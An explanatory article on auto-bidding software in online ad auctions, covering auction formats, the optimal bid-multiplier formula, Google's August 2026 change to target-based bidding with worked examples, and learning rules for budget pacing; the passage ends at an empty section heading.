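# Auto-bidding agents in online advertising: truthful bidding, learning and market outcomes

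## What is auto-bidding, and who runs the bidder?

Auto-bidding is the use of software to set an advertiser's bids in online ad auctions. The advertiser chooses a goal, such as maximizing sales, and a limit, such as a daily budget or an average cost per sale. The software, which economists call an auto-bidder or auto-bidding agent, turns these into a bid each time an ad slot comes up for sale. Google, Meta and most other large sellers of advertising supply these agents to their customers, so the company that runs the auction often runs the bidder too.

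Auction theory traditionally assumes that a bidder knows what an item is worth and chooses a bid. An advertiser who uses an auto-bidder chooses an instruction, and software written by someone else sets the bids.

### One ad slot, from page load to payment

When someone searches for trail running shoes, the search company gathers the ads that could appear for that query and holds an auction among them while the results page loads. Prediction models first estimate, for each ad, how likely this person is to click on it (the predicted click rate) and how likely a click is to lead to a conversion (the predicted conversion rate). A conversion can be a sale, a sign-up or an app install.

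Three shops compete. Shop A earns $60 on a pair of shoes before advertising costs, and one click in twenty on its ad should lead to a sale. A click is therefore worth 0.05 × $60 = $3 to shop A. By the same arithmetic, a click is worth $2 to shop B and $1 to shop C.

Search advertisers mostly pay per click, but the company sells impressions, or showings of an ad. It therefore usually ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate, which is the revenue it can expect from showing each one. If all three shops bid what a click is worth to them, and the predicted click rate is 10% for A and C and 12% for B, then A scores 30 cents, B 24 cents and C 10 cents, and A gets the slot. Under a second-price rule, A pays only if the person clicks. The price is $2.40, the lowest bid that would have matched B's score, since 10% of $2.40 is 24 cents.

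OpenAI uses a rule of this kind for the ads below ChatGPT's answers. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, the company runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and its selection system uses the current conversation, the ad's text and the page it links to.

### Four auction formats

To compare formats, give all three ads the same click rate, so that only the bids matter.

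A second-price auction gives the slot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. For a profit maximiser, meaning a bidder that maximises value minus payment, the best policy is to bid its true value, whatever its rivals do. Its own bid determines whether it wins, but the highest rival bid determines what it pays. Suppose advertiser A values a click at $3. If the highest rival bid is $2, bidding $3 earns A a profit of $1 a click, while bidding $1.80 loses the auction and earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is $3.50, A is better off losing, because a bid of $4 would win but A would pay $3.50 for a click worth $3. No other bid ever does better than $3, and some do worse. Economists call an auction with this property truthful.

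The argument assumes that A cares about profit, knows what a click is worth, and can treat each auction on its own. A fixed daily budget breaks the last assumption, because a dollar that A spends in the morning is no longer available in the afternoon.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder pays its own bid. A bid of $3 would now earn A nothing, so A does better to guess that B will bid about $2 and bid slightly more. The best bid therefore depends on a forecast of rivals' bids. The format is nonetheless common. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers.

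A results page usually has more than one ad position, and two auction formats extend the second-price auction to handle this. In the generalised second-price auction (GSP), long the standard for search ads, the highest bidder gets the top position, the next bidder gets the one below, and so on, and each pays the bid just below its own. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction (VCG) ranks bidders in the same order, but each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

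Suppose the top position gets 10 clicks per hundred page loads and the lower one gets 6. With A present, B takes the lower position and gets 6 × $2 = $12 of value, while C gets none. Without A, B would move up and get 10 × $2 = $20, and C would get 6 × $1 = $6. The others lose $26 − $12 = $14 because A is present, so A pays $14 under VCG. The table shows A's result when all three shops bid their true values.

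| Format | Positions | A pays | A's profit | Can A gain by bidding below $3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1 | $20 | $10 | No |
| First-price | 1 | $30 | $0 | Yes |
| GSP | 2 | $20 | $10 | Yes: a bid of $1.50 takes the lower position, for a profit of $12 |
| VCG | 2 | $14 | $16 | No: the lower position would give $12 |

GSP resembles a second-price auction, but it isn't truthful, meaning that an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding something other than its true value. Advertiser A may be tempted to bid less and drop to the lower position, where it gets four fewer clicks but pays $1 for each instead of $2. VCG removes this incentive by charging less for the top position. With a single position, both formats reduce to the ordinary second-price auction. Much of the theory of auto-bidding assumes a truthful auction because an agent with a budget or a target can then bid optimally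 by using a fixed multiple of value, as Aggarwal and colleagues show.

### From keyword bids to goals

Search advertisers used to choose keywords, the words or phrases that could trigger an ad, and set a bid for each by hand. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a guide that promotes the company's own agent, says that busy advertisers often adjusted only their most important keywords, and that one bid had to cover very different searches. Its example is a mortgage lender whose conversion rate on phones is 20% lower than on computers. The lender cuts its phone bids by 20% and so underbids in the mornings, when people research loans on their phones before work. An agent that sets a separate bid for each auction can consider the hour, device, city, browser and exact words of the query together.

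The oldest of these products is budget optimisation, in which the advertiser chooses keywords and a daily budget and the agent tries to buy as many clicks as it can. Next came target cost per acquisition (target CPA), in which the advertiser asks for as many conversions as possible at a stated average cost. Target return on ad spend (target ROAS) does the same for conversions of unequal value, so that a $200 order counts for more than a $20 one. Google introduced its first conversion-based bidder, Conversion Optimizer, in 2007, and the Target CPA and Target ROAS strategies in 2013.

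Both targets are averages. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* explains that with a target of $10, some conversions will cost more and some less, and the agent bids to bring the average to $10. The remaining manual controls also work by changing the target. If the advertiser adds 40% for mobile devices, Google raises the target there to $14 and the agent still sets the bids. Google does not guarantee the result, because competition and actual conversion rates can differ from its predictions. In August 2026 it changed how the agent treats targets in campaigns that run short of budget.

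Fully automated campaigns take over more than the bid. In Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, text and images, and Google decides where to run the ads across search, shopping listings, YouTube and other sites. Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns, launched in 2022, automate the choice of audience, placement and budget split. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google added AI Max in May 2025 to match advertisers' existing search campaigns to additional searches. Half a million advertisers had adopted it by July 2026, according to figures from Google's Philipp Schindler that PPC Land (2026) published.

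The broadest figure on adoption comes from Google, which says that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. This figure is based on internal data from March and April 2021 and measures the share of advertisers, not of spending. Meta (2025) told investors in October 2025 that spending through its end-to-end AI ad tools had passed an annual rate of $60 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, its finance chief put the annual rate for Advantage+ above $75 billion, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Meta's advertising revenue that quarter was $59.36 billion, or about $237 billion a year, so Advantage+ accounted for a little under a third of it.

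Among agencies' clients, the share of ad spending that goes to automated campaigns has not risen steadily. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q4 2025* covers programmes that spend over $4 billion a year. Among brands that ran both Performance Max and ordinary Google shopping campaigns, Performance Max took 69% of shopping-ad spending in late 2024, 53% in early 2025 and 62% in late 2025. Advantage+ sales campaigns fell from 38% of retailers' Meta spending in early 2025 to 27% by the end of the year. Tinuiti's later report, as summarised by the advertising-tool vendor Karooya, puts Performance Max at 60% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 67% a quarter earlier. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads for ecommerce is a game of PMax, PMax, Pmax!* reports that among clients of another firm, Smarter Ecommerce, Performance Max's share peaked at nearly 82% in May 2024 and then declined slowly.

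These declines don't imply a return to hand-set bids, since an ordinary Google shopping campaign can run on target ROAS and an ordinary Meta campaign can leave the bid to Meta. The agency figures track how much else advertisers hand over along with the bid, so they understate the use of auto-bidding.

### ChatGPT Ads: automation as the default

OpenAI went through much of the same progression in half a year. It began an advertising pilot in the United States in February 2026 and on 5 May opened its Ads Manager, the tool for buying ads, to all American businesses. Buyers set a maximum price, either per thousand impressions or per click, and OpenAI suggested starting at $3 to $5 a click. In June it added campaigns that optimise for conversions.

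In August, OpenAI introduced Maximize results, a bid strategy that doesn't require advertisers to set a price. Its software sets and adjusts bids to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows. OpenAI selects this strategy by default for eligible new ad groups, the units of a campaign at which advertisers set bids, according to its *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*. The company does not promise a particular cost per click or per sale "at this time". An advertiser who wants a ceiling has to switch to a manual maximum bid.

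Google has long offered strategies that spend a budget without a cost target. PPC Land (2026) considers OpenAI's approach new because it makes such a strategy the default in a market so young that few buyers know what a reasonable price is. It adds that advertisers must switch to manual bidding separately for each ad group, and that OpenAI has published nothing on how the software sets its bids. PPC Land's worry is reasonable, though it rests on the product's design and not on data about what advertisers pay in such ad groups.

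### Three layers, and who owns the middle one

An auto-bidding market has three layers. The advertiser reports to the agent, the agent bids, and the auction allocates the slots and charges for them. Shop A might report a budget of $200 a day and a target CPA of $40. It also reports its sales, usually through tracking code on its website, and decides which customer actions count as conversions. The agent combines the report with predictions for each query and sends the auction a bid, but not the report or predictions behind it.

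Information is lost between the layers. Shop A earns $60 on a sale, but it has told the agent only $40. The agent cannot tell from its instructions whether the shop would gladly pay $55 for one more sale or would lose money at $41.

Either the platform that sells the ads or an outside company can run the bidding agent. Outside agents include search-management tools and demand-side platforms, which buy ad space for advertisers from many sellers. The selling platform's agent generally has better information. Google says its agent uses signals that an advertiser's manual adjustments cannot, including the operating system, the browser, the ad's wording and the actual query. But an outside agent can move a client's money from one seller to another, which a selling platform has no reason to have its own agent do.

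Who owns the bidder also affects incentives, because a platform receives the money its own agent spends. Many outside firms have a similar incentive to spend more, since they charge a percentage of spending. The distinction between platform and outside bidders is not always clear. An advertiser can use an outside search tool and still leave each bid to Google's agent, and Google owns a large demand-side platform, Display & Video 360, from which it removed manual bid multipliers in May 2025.

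### What "do auto-bidders bid truthfully?" can mean

People who ask this may have any of three questions in mind, and an answer to one settles neither of the others.

The agent's bid in the auction can differ from what a click is worth to the advertiser. Suppose shop A sets a target average cost of $40 per sale, and 5% of clicks lead to a sale. A click at exactly the target price then costs $2. If the agent has already bought some clicks at $1.20, it can bid $2.60 for others and still keep the average at $40 per sale. That bid is below the $3 a click is worth to shop A because the shop asked the agent to meet a cost target, not to maximize profit.

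An advertiser may not report its true target to the bidding agent. Shop A, for example, may be willing to pay $40 per sale but enter $30, hoping that the software will find cheaper clicks. Whether this benefits the shop depends on how the agent responds to the target and what rival agents then do. The auction format alone does not determine this, because a truthful auction guarantees only that a profit maximiser who bids directly has no reason to misstate its value.

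A platform that runs an advertiser's bidding agent may not run it in the advertiser's interest. If a shop sets a target of $40 per sale, an agent that spends exactly $40 has met it even if it could have bought the same sales for $34 each, and the shop has no easy way to find out. The issue came up in the American antitrust case over Google's search business. Slides from the plaintiffs, who include the US Department of Justice, quote testimony by the Google executive Jerry Dischler that the company runs roughly a thousand experiments a year on search ads, about a fifth of them related to the auction. Google's expert witness argued that announcing every auction change would hardly alter bidding, since advertisers work out their bids by experiment or leave them to Google's agent. The plaintiffs replied that auto-bidding does not remove the need for disclosure. The court has since ordered Google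 to disclose changes to its ad auctions, as PPC Land reported, but this would not necessarily tell advertisers if their agents began to bid differently in an unchanged auction.

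## Does an auto-bidder maximise the advertiser's profit?

An auto-bidder usually doesn't maximise profit, because the advertiser hasn't asked it to. An instruction such as "as many sales as possible at an average cost of $6" leaves out what a sale is worth. An agent that follows it will keep buying sales even when each additional one loses money, as long as cheaper earlier sales keep the average at $6.

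### Two models of a bidder

Auction theory starts from a bidder that maximises profit, but research on auto-bidding mostly starts from the value maximiser, which tries to win as many clicks or conversions, or as much sales revenue, as it can. Spending appears only as a limit, which can be a budget, a return-on-spend constraint or both. A return-on-spend constraint caps total payment at T times the total value won, where T is the allowed spend per unit of value. For a target CPA of $6, value is the number of conversions and T is $6. For a target ROAS of 500%, value is sales revenue and T is 20 cents per dollar of sales.

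If a conversion is worth $6 and costs $7, a profit maximiser refuses it, while a value maximiser buys it if it can stay within its average-cost limit and its budget.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for using the second model. Companies often fix an advertising budget first and then look for the most reach it will buy. They can check afterwards whether an agent delivered conversions at the promised cost, whereas checking that it maximised profit would require knowing what other bids would have earned. They also often can't say exactly how much a click or an impression is worth to them.

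These are good reasons for an advertiser to phrase its instruction this way, but they don't show that advertisers are indifferent to profit. Average cost is easy to check, but an agent can pass that check and still overpay. A company that can't work out what a sale is worth still has to enter some number as its target. The value maximiser is therefore a better model of the instruction, and of the software that carries it out, than of the company that gives it. It remains standard in that role. For example, *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) has the agent collect as much value as it can within a budget, with a CPA limit as a common addition.

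### The best bid in a truthful auction

Suppose an agent could see the whole day in advance. For each auction j it would know the value v_j of winning and the price p_j, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid. Let x_j be 1 if the agent buys item j and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget B and a target T, the agent's problem is to

maximise Σ v_j·x_j

subject to Σ p_j·x_j ≤ B and Σ p_j·x_j ≤ T·Σ v_j·x_j.

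Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, solved a general version of this problem. They let x_j take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, which puts a price on each constraint. This shadow price is the extra value that one more dollar of room would bring. Write a for the shadow price of the target and c for the shadow price of the budget. The dual is to

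minimise c·B + Σ δ_j

subject to δ_j ≥ v_j − a·(p_j − T·v_j) − c·p_j, with a, c and every δ_j at least zero.

The right-hand side of the constraint is the net gain from buying item j. It equals the item's value v_j minus two deductions. The first is c for each dollar of the price p_j, which comes out of the agent's budget. The second is a for each dollar by which p_j exceeds T·v_j, the amount the target rate allows for an item of that value. When p_j is below T·v_j, this excess is negative, so buying the item lets the agent buy others above the target rate.

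At the optimum the agent buys every item with a positive net gain and none with a negative one. Rearranging the expression shows that the net gain is positive exactly when p_j is below

b_j = v_j·(1 + T·a)/(a + c).

This threshold is the optimal bid. In a second-price auction, an agent that bids b_j wins item j when its price p_j is below b_j, and pays p_j, so it buys the right items without knowing prices in advance. The agent needs only a and c, which it must estimate from past auctions and correct as it spends. The factor that multiplies v_j, called the bid multiplier, is the same in every auction, and bidding this way is called uniform bidding or pacing.

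Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove that, for an agent with a budget and a target, the rule falls short of the best possible result by at most the value of four impressions and exceeds each limit by at most four impressions. The proof assumes that rivals' bids are fixed and that the agent predicts value correctly.

A constraint binds when the agent is at its limit and is slack otherwise. A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero, which gives two simple cases.

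If only the budget binds, a is zero and the agent bids v/c, so raising the target from $6 to $60 would not change the bid.

If only the target binds, c is zero and the bid is v·(T + 1/a), which is always more than T·v. Shop A's agent was in this position when it could bid $2.60 for a click although its target implied $2. Such an agent has no reason to bid less than T·v in a second-price auction, because any item it can buy for less than T·v adds value and loosens the constraint. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) assumes that agents behave this way.

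The same method gives the bid for a profit maximiser. Subtracting payments from the objective adds 1 to the denominator, so the bid becomes v·(1 + T·a)/(1 + a + c), with v now in dollars. This equals the truthful bid, v, when there are no limits, and v/(1 + c) when there is only a budget.

The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues uses τ for the target in two different senses. In its constraint, τ is the value required per dollar spent, but in its bid formula, τ is the spending allowed per unit of value, as T is here.

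### A worked example

Suppose an advertiser in a second-price auction can get ten conversions at each of five prices set by rivals' bids: $2, $4, $6, $8 and $14.

A value maximiser with a target of $6 per conversion and no budget limit first buys every conversion that costs up to $8. It gets 40 conversions for $200, an average of $5, so it has spent $40 less than the target allows. Each $14 conversion costs $8 more than the target, so it can afford five of them. It ends with 45 conversions for $270, an average of exactly $6.

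If a conversion is worth $6 to the advertiser, the auto-bidder's purchases earn no profit. A profit maximiser with the same valuation would buy only the conversions that cost $6 or less, getting 30 for $120 and earning $60.

| Agent | Conversions | Spend | Average cost | Highest price paid | Profit at $6 a conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser, value $6 | 30 | $120 | $4 | $6 | $60 |
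| Value maximiser, $6 target | 45 | $270 | $6 | $14 | $0 |
| Value maximiser, $6 target, $120 budget | 30 | $120 | $4 | $6 | $60 |

The example agrees with the formula. A $14 conversion uses $8 of room under the $6 target, so one more dollar of room would buy an eighth of a conversion. That makes a equal to 1/8 and the bid $6 + $8 = $14 per conversion. In each auction, the agent bids as a profit maximiser would if a conversion were worth $14.

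In the last row, the budget runs out before the average cost per conversion reaches the $6 target, so the target doesn't constrain the agent, and it makes the same purchases as the profit maximiser. This match depends on the size of the budget. With $200, the agent would buy 40 conversions at an average of $5, paying $8 each for the last ten and making a profit of $40.

An advertiser can also steer a value maximiser towards profit by entering a lower target. With a target of $4 and no budget limit, the agent buys the same 30 conversions for $120. The $4 is the average cost of the profitable purchases, not what a conversion is worth to the advertiser or what it would pay for one more. To find this average, the advertiser must know what conversions cost at every volume.

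### Why uniform bidding fails in first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so an agent can bid $14 per conversion everywhere and still get some conversions for $2. In a first-price auction, an agent that bids the same amount per conversion everywhere pays that amount for each one it wins.

With a $6 target, the best uniform bid in the example is then $6. If ties go to the agent, it wins 30 conversions and pays $180. An agent that knew each rival's bid could match it, paying $2 for some conversions and $14 for others, and would again get 45 for $270. The uniform bidder wins 15 fewer conversions because it overpays for the first 20.

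Real agents don't know rivals' bids in advance, so they have to predict them. For example, if conversions tend to be cheaper at night, the agent should bid less then, even when a conversion is just as likely as during the day. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the optimal bid in a non-truthful auction is a non-linear function of value, so no single multiplier is right for all auctions.

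The generalised second-price auction causes a different problem, which is that it can put an ad in a less profitable position. In the earlier example with two ad positions, a bid of $3 a click puts shop A in the top position, where it makes a profit of $10. If a click is worth $3 to A, the lower position would earn it $12. So if the formula produces a bid of $3, the linear programme's solution has A in the lower position, but the auction puts it in the top one. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove more generally that their guarantee holds if and only if the auction is truthful, because only a truthful auction always gives a bidder the position that is most profitable at its bid.

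### Google's change of August 2026

In the model, a campaign that runs out of budget can easily beat its target. Advertisers had long seen this happen, and many relied on it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Ending Target Overperformance* describes a campaign with a $50 target CPA that brings in leads at $35 for a year while spending its whole budget each month. According to a Google slide reported in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026), this happened because Google's system lowered the bids of such campaigns to keep them within budget, as the v/c rule does.

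Google began to change this behaviour on 17 August 2026 and finished the rollout on 27 August, according to the help page that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*. Budget-limited campaigns now track their stated target. In *Changes to target based bid strategies*, Google gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that has been getting conversions at $5. Its cost per conversion will move closer to $10 unless the advertiser edits the target.

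The change covers Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Demand Gen and Travel campaigns, and leaves the auction itself unchanged. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, as did campaigns with budget to spare. The correction works in only one direction. PPC Land's *Google puts ad group targets in scope* (2026) reports that Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, said the update would not help when asked about a campaign with a $100 target that pays $125 per conversion.

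In the worked example, a campaign with a $6 target and a $120 budget used to get 30 conversions. If it now pays $6 per conversion on average, it gets 20. The table makes the same comparison for other budgets.

| Budget | Value maximiser with a $6 ceiling | Agent that tracks $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20 conversions at $3 | 10 at $6 |
| $120 | 30 at $4 | 20 at $6 |
| $200 | 40 at $5 | 33 at $6 |
| $270 | 45 at $6 | 45 at $6 |

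An agent that enters the same bid in every auction cannot produce the figures in the right-hand column when it spends less than $270. If it spends $120 this way, it buys the 30 cheapest conversions at an average of $4. To spend the same money at an average of $6, it has to pass up conversions that it could have bought for $2 or $4. It could, for example, bid $14, as if it had no budget limit, but enter only four-ninths of the auctions, which would bring 20 conversions for $120.

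Google hasn't published its method. Marvin has said that affected campaigns may enter different auctions than before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Video Q&A On August 17 Bidding Update* (2026). In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, Frederick Vallaeys, who runs the advertising-software company Optmyzr, lists four possibilities: higher bids, different auctions, altered pacing and shifts between channels.

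This departs from the standard model, in which the target is a ceiling. *Autobidding with Constraints*, by three Google researchers, describes the target CPA product as requiring that average cost not exceed T. Tracking a target requires a floor as well. *Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (2025) comes closer, with a linear programme that sets both a minimum and a maximum cost per click, but earlier formulations it cites set only the maximum.

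Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* suggests that advertisers with a strictly fixed budget switch to "Maximize conversions", a strategy that spends the budget without a target. In the example, that strategy would buy 30 conversions for $120, an average of $4 each. The campaign with a $6 target gets only 20 for the same money, although the 30 would have easily met its target. This departs from the standard model, in which removing a slack constraint never changes the result.

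### Google's case and its critics

Google argues that the new behaviour is more predictable. Under the old behaviour, an advertiser who raised the budget of a successful campaign often saw its cost per conversion jump. In the table, each budget increase between $60 and $270 raises the average cost in the middle column, because the cheapest conversions are already taken. An agent that tracks an average of $6 gets twice as many conversions from twice the budget, until it runs out of conversions at that average.

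In *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), advertising specialist Aaron Levy describes a campaign that pays $8 against a $12 target, then $16 after its budget doubles. The standard model allows the cost to rise to $12 but no further, so an outcome like Levy's would be a real fault in the old system. The ordinary rise in cost, by contrast, is just the effect of buying more. In the example, Google's remedy makes growth smoother by giving small budgets a worse deal, and it doesn't help large ones.

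Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), an agency that manages Google campaigns for retailers, defended the change in the same discussion, arguing that the old system had become too cautious and was passing up auctions that would still have met the target. That would be a strong criticism of an agent with money left over, but a budget-limited agent spends its whole budget, so it gets the most conversions by buying the cheapest ones first. Kirk Williams, another specialist, asked whether Google was building its system "to literally choose to be dumber when limited by budget". In the model, the change does give a budget-limited agent fewer conversions per dollar.

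A better defence is that Google may never have promised the extra efficiency. Jyll Saskin Gales, who hosts a podcast on Google Ads, says she had never seen it guaranteed or documented, and that it didn't always appear. She advises advertisers who want a $5 cost to ask for $5. Google's help page calls the target a "desired average cost per conversion", which fits her reading better than the idea of a ceiling.

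Toni Poulain, of the media agency Goodway Group, objects to the change in *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*. Poulain argues that Google now treats the target as a price the advertiser has agreed to pay, and that a company that earns more when advertisers spend more shouldn't be the one to interpret that target. Google responds that the update does not directly raise anyone's spending, because budgets still apply.

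That answer is correct for each campaign but incomplete for the market. The campaign in the example pays Google $120 both before and after the change, but afterwards it gets fewer ad slots for the money, and Google can sell the rest to someone else. Google also recommends that advertisers who use targets keep their budgets comfortably above what they normally spend. It is unknown whether the change has increased Google's revenue, because no published figures isolate its effect. Poulain's agency and Vallaeys's software company both sell supervision of automated bidding, so they too could gain from advertisers' distrust of it.

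### What happened to costs

The early data come from agencies that compared their clients' campaigns before and after the change, not from experiments. Rijo reports that in smec's data, the median budget-limited campaign had been returning about a fifth more than its ROAS target, and that this surplus had almost disappeared three weeks later. At one British homeware retailer, the cost per click rose from about 17 pence to 27 pence in a week. Google had announced a shift in this direction, but the speed surprised smec's analysts because Google had promised a gradual adjustment.

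Ryan also found that median click prices diverged, rising for budget-limited campaigns while cheap clicks became available to other campaigns (Schwartz, 2026, *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*). The example would predict this if budget-limited agents bid more and passed up cheap auctions.

Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) compares the week of 17 to 23 August with the average of the previous three weeks across dozens of advertisers. On search campaigns, the price of a click rose 4%, the conversion rate fell 15% and the cost per conversion rose 21%. Campaigns on target CPA stayed fairly close to their earlier results, while those on target ROAS saw their return fall 32%. Even campaigns with budget to spare, which Google says it didn't change, got cheaper clicks that converted less often.

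Amsive warns that its figures don't establish cause, and Google was still rolling out the change at the time. There is also reason to doubt the fall in conversions, because some customers buy days or weeks after they click, so the latest week in such a comparison tends to look worse than it will later. Click prices don't have this delay, which makes smec's price data easier to interpret.

The two agencies report opposite shifts in why ads miss auctions, which bears on the mechanism. An ad can miss an auction because its campaign is short of money or because its bid is too low. In Ryan's chart, budget-limited campaigns lost showings mostly because of low bids before August and mostly because of budget after the update. Amsive saw a shift towards losses from low rank. Ryan's pattern fits an agent that now bids high and enters fewer auctions. Ryan's chart also covers a longer period, but two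 charts from two sets of clients can't settle the question.

### Targets set loosely on purpose

Some advertisers had exploited the old behaviour. Joey Bidner, quoted by Search Engine Journal, said that several of his best accounts intentionally ran with a high target CPA or a low target ROAS. The budget determined how much the agent bought, and the target served only as a safety limit. In the formula, this is a campaign with a equal to zero, where the target doesn't affect the bid until prices rise sharply.

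After the change, the same setting is an instruction to pay more. Such an advertiser can lower the target to match recent results or drop it, but the example shows that neither restores the old arrangement.

In the campaign with a $6 target and a $120 budget, the advertiser can get its 30 conversions back by lowering the target to $4. But if every price then rises by $1, the agent can buy only 20 conversions, for $80, before its average cost per conversion reaches $4, and $40 of the budget goes unspent. With the $6 target, the agent would have spent the full $120 and bought about 26 conversions at $4.67 each.

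If the advertiser switches to "Maximize conversions" instead, it faces the opposite risk. On a day when every price triples, the agent spends $120 on 15 conversions at $8 each. Under the old setting, it would have stopped after ten, at $6. Vallaeys says advertisers have lost a form of "dual control", and his account of the formula is right on the main point, that a slack target has no effect on the bid.

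An advertiser can still recreate the old arrangement manually by watching results and adjusting the target as prices change. Google offers a tool that suggests a new target based on recent performance, but not for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions. Whether an advertiser gains by misstating its target when rival agents respond is a separate question, which depends on the equilibrium among the agents.

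The agent also can't work out exactly what to bid from a new target alone. Google product manager Tal Akabas said in October 2026 that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*). In the example without a budget, cutting the target from $6 to $4 would then lower the bid from $14 to $9.33. At that bid, the agent buys 40 conversions at an average of $5, which is above the new target. The correct bid is below $8, and the agent can find it only by seeing what its purchases cost.

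## How does an auto-bidder learn what to bid?

The best bid depends on shadow prices that reflect the whole day's auctions, but an auto-bidder has to place its first bid before it has seen any of those auctions. It starts with a guess, then compares its spending with its limits and raises or lowers its bid multiplier.

### Regret

Regret measures how much an agent loses by having to learn what to bid. It is the gap between what the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose an agent with a $120 budget buys 26 conversions in a day, when the best fixed bid, $6 per conversion, would have bought 30 for the same money. Its regret for the day is four conversions.

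A learning algorithm is judged by how its regret grows with the number of auctions, N. If regret grows in proportion to N, its average loss per auction never shrinks. If regret grows like √N, a shortfall of 100 auctions' worth of value over 10,000 auctions becomes 1,000 over a million, so the average loss falls from 1% to 0.1%. An algorithm whose average loss goes to zero is called a no-regret algorithm. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √N, even with only two actions and a market that doesn't change.

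### Dual gradient descent

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, studied a simple four-step rule that a profit-maximising bidder with a budget can use to learn what to bid in second-price auctions.

1. Divide the budget by the number of auctions to get ρ, the allowance per auction. Set the budget's shadow price, c, to zero.
2. In each auction, bid v/(1 + c), or whatever is left of the budget if that is less.
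3. Record the payment z, which is zero after a loss.
4. Change c to c + ε·(z − ρ), keeping it between zero and a fixed ceiling. The step size ε is usually about 1/√N.

Take a budget of $100 for 100 auctions, so that ρ is $1 and ε is 0.1.

| Auction | Value | c | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 0 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | $3.00 | 0.20 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 0.30 |
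| 3 | $3.90 | 0.30 | $3.00 | $3.20 | $0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | $3.00 | 0.20 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $5.00 | 0.25 | $4.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 | 0.50 |

The agent begins by bidding its full value and overspends, so c rises and its bids shrink. In the third auction it loses a click that would have earned it 70 cents, and c falls again because it spent nothing. After five auctions it has spent $10, twice its allowance, and in the sixth it will bid only two-thirds of its value. (The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues prints the update with the opposite sign, which would make an agent that had overspent bid more.)

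The method's name comes from the dual problem. For a profit maximiser with a budget, each auction adds c·ρ + max(0, v − (1 + c)·p) to the dual objective, where p is the price. The slope of this term in c is ρ − p if the agent wins and ρ if it loses, which is ρ minus the payment in both cases. Step 4 moves c slightly down that slope, using only the agent's own payments, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how prices are distributed.

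The guarantee assumes that each auction's value and price come from the same unknown distribution, independently of the other auctions. Regret is then of order √N. The agent also can't run out of money very early. By the bound that Gaitonde and colleagues restate, an agent with values of up to $5 and a $1 allowance stops at most 45 auctions early out of 100, about 400 early out of 10,000 and about 4,000 early out of a million. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a campaign that enters only a hundred auctions.

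### When the afternoon is unlike the morning

The guarantee fails if an adversary chooses the auctions, because of what researchers call the spend-or-save dilemma. Suppose an agent with $100 can buy 100 clicks in the morning, each worth $2 and costing $1. In the afternoon, there will be either 100 clicks worth $5 each at the same price, or none. If the agent spends everything in the morning, it may make a profit of $100 when it could have made $400. If it waits, it may make nothing when it could have made $100. If it splits the money, it loses a large share of the possible profit either way, and adding more auctions doesn't help.

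Here, dual gradient descent guarantees a fraction of the hindsight optimum equal to the allowance per auction divided by the highest value. With a $1 allowance and values of up to $5, that fraction is a fifth. Balseiro and Gur show that no algorithm can guarantee a larger one.

Gaitonde and colleagues instead compare the agent with a "perfect pacing sequence", the series of multipliers at which expected spending in every auction equals the allowance. Average regret against this benchmark approaches zero even when rivals adapt, as long as the ideal multiplier doesn't change too much. But the benchmark spreads spending evenly, which isn't always the best use of the budget, and in the example above it would split the money.

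Real traffic lies between the two extremes. In *BAT*, Khirianova, Solodneva and colleagues (2025) published auction logs from the classified-ads site Avito, where traffic is 30 times as heavy at noon as at 3 a.m. Calculating the allowance ρ requires a forecast of how many auctions remain, so an agent that assumed constant traffic would misjudge ρ for most of the day. One bidder that Avito has used in production includes a traffic forecast in its controller.

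### Learning to meet a cost target

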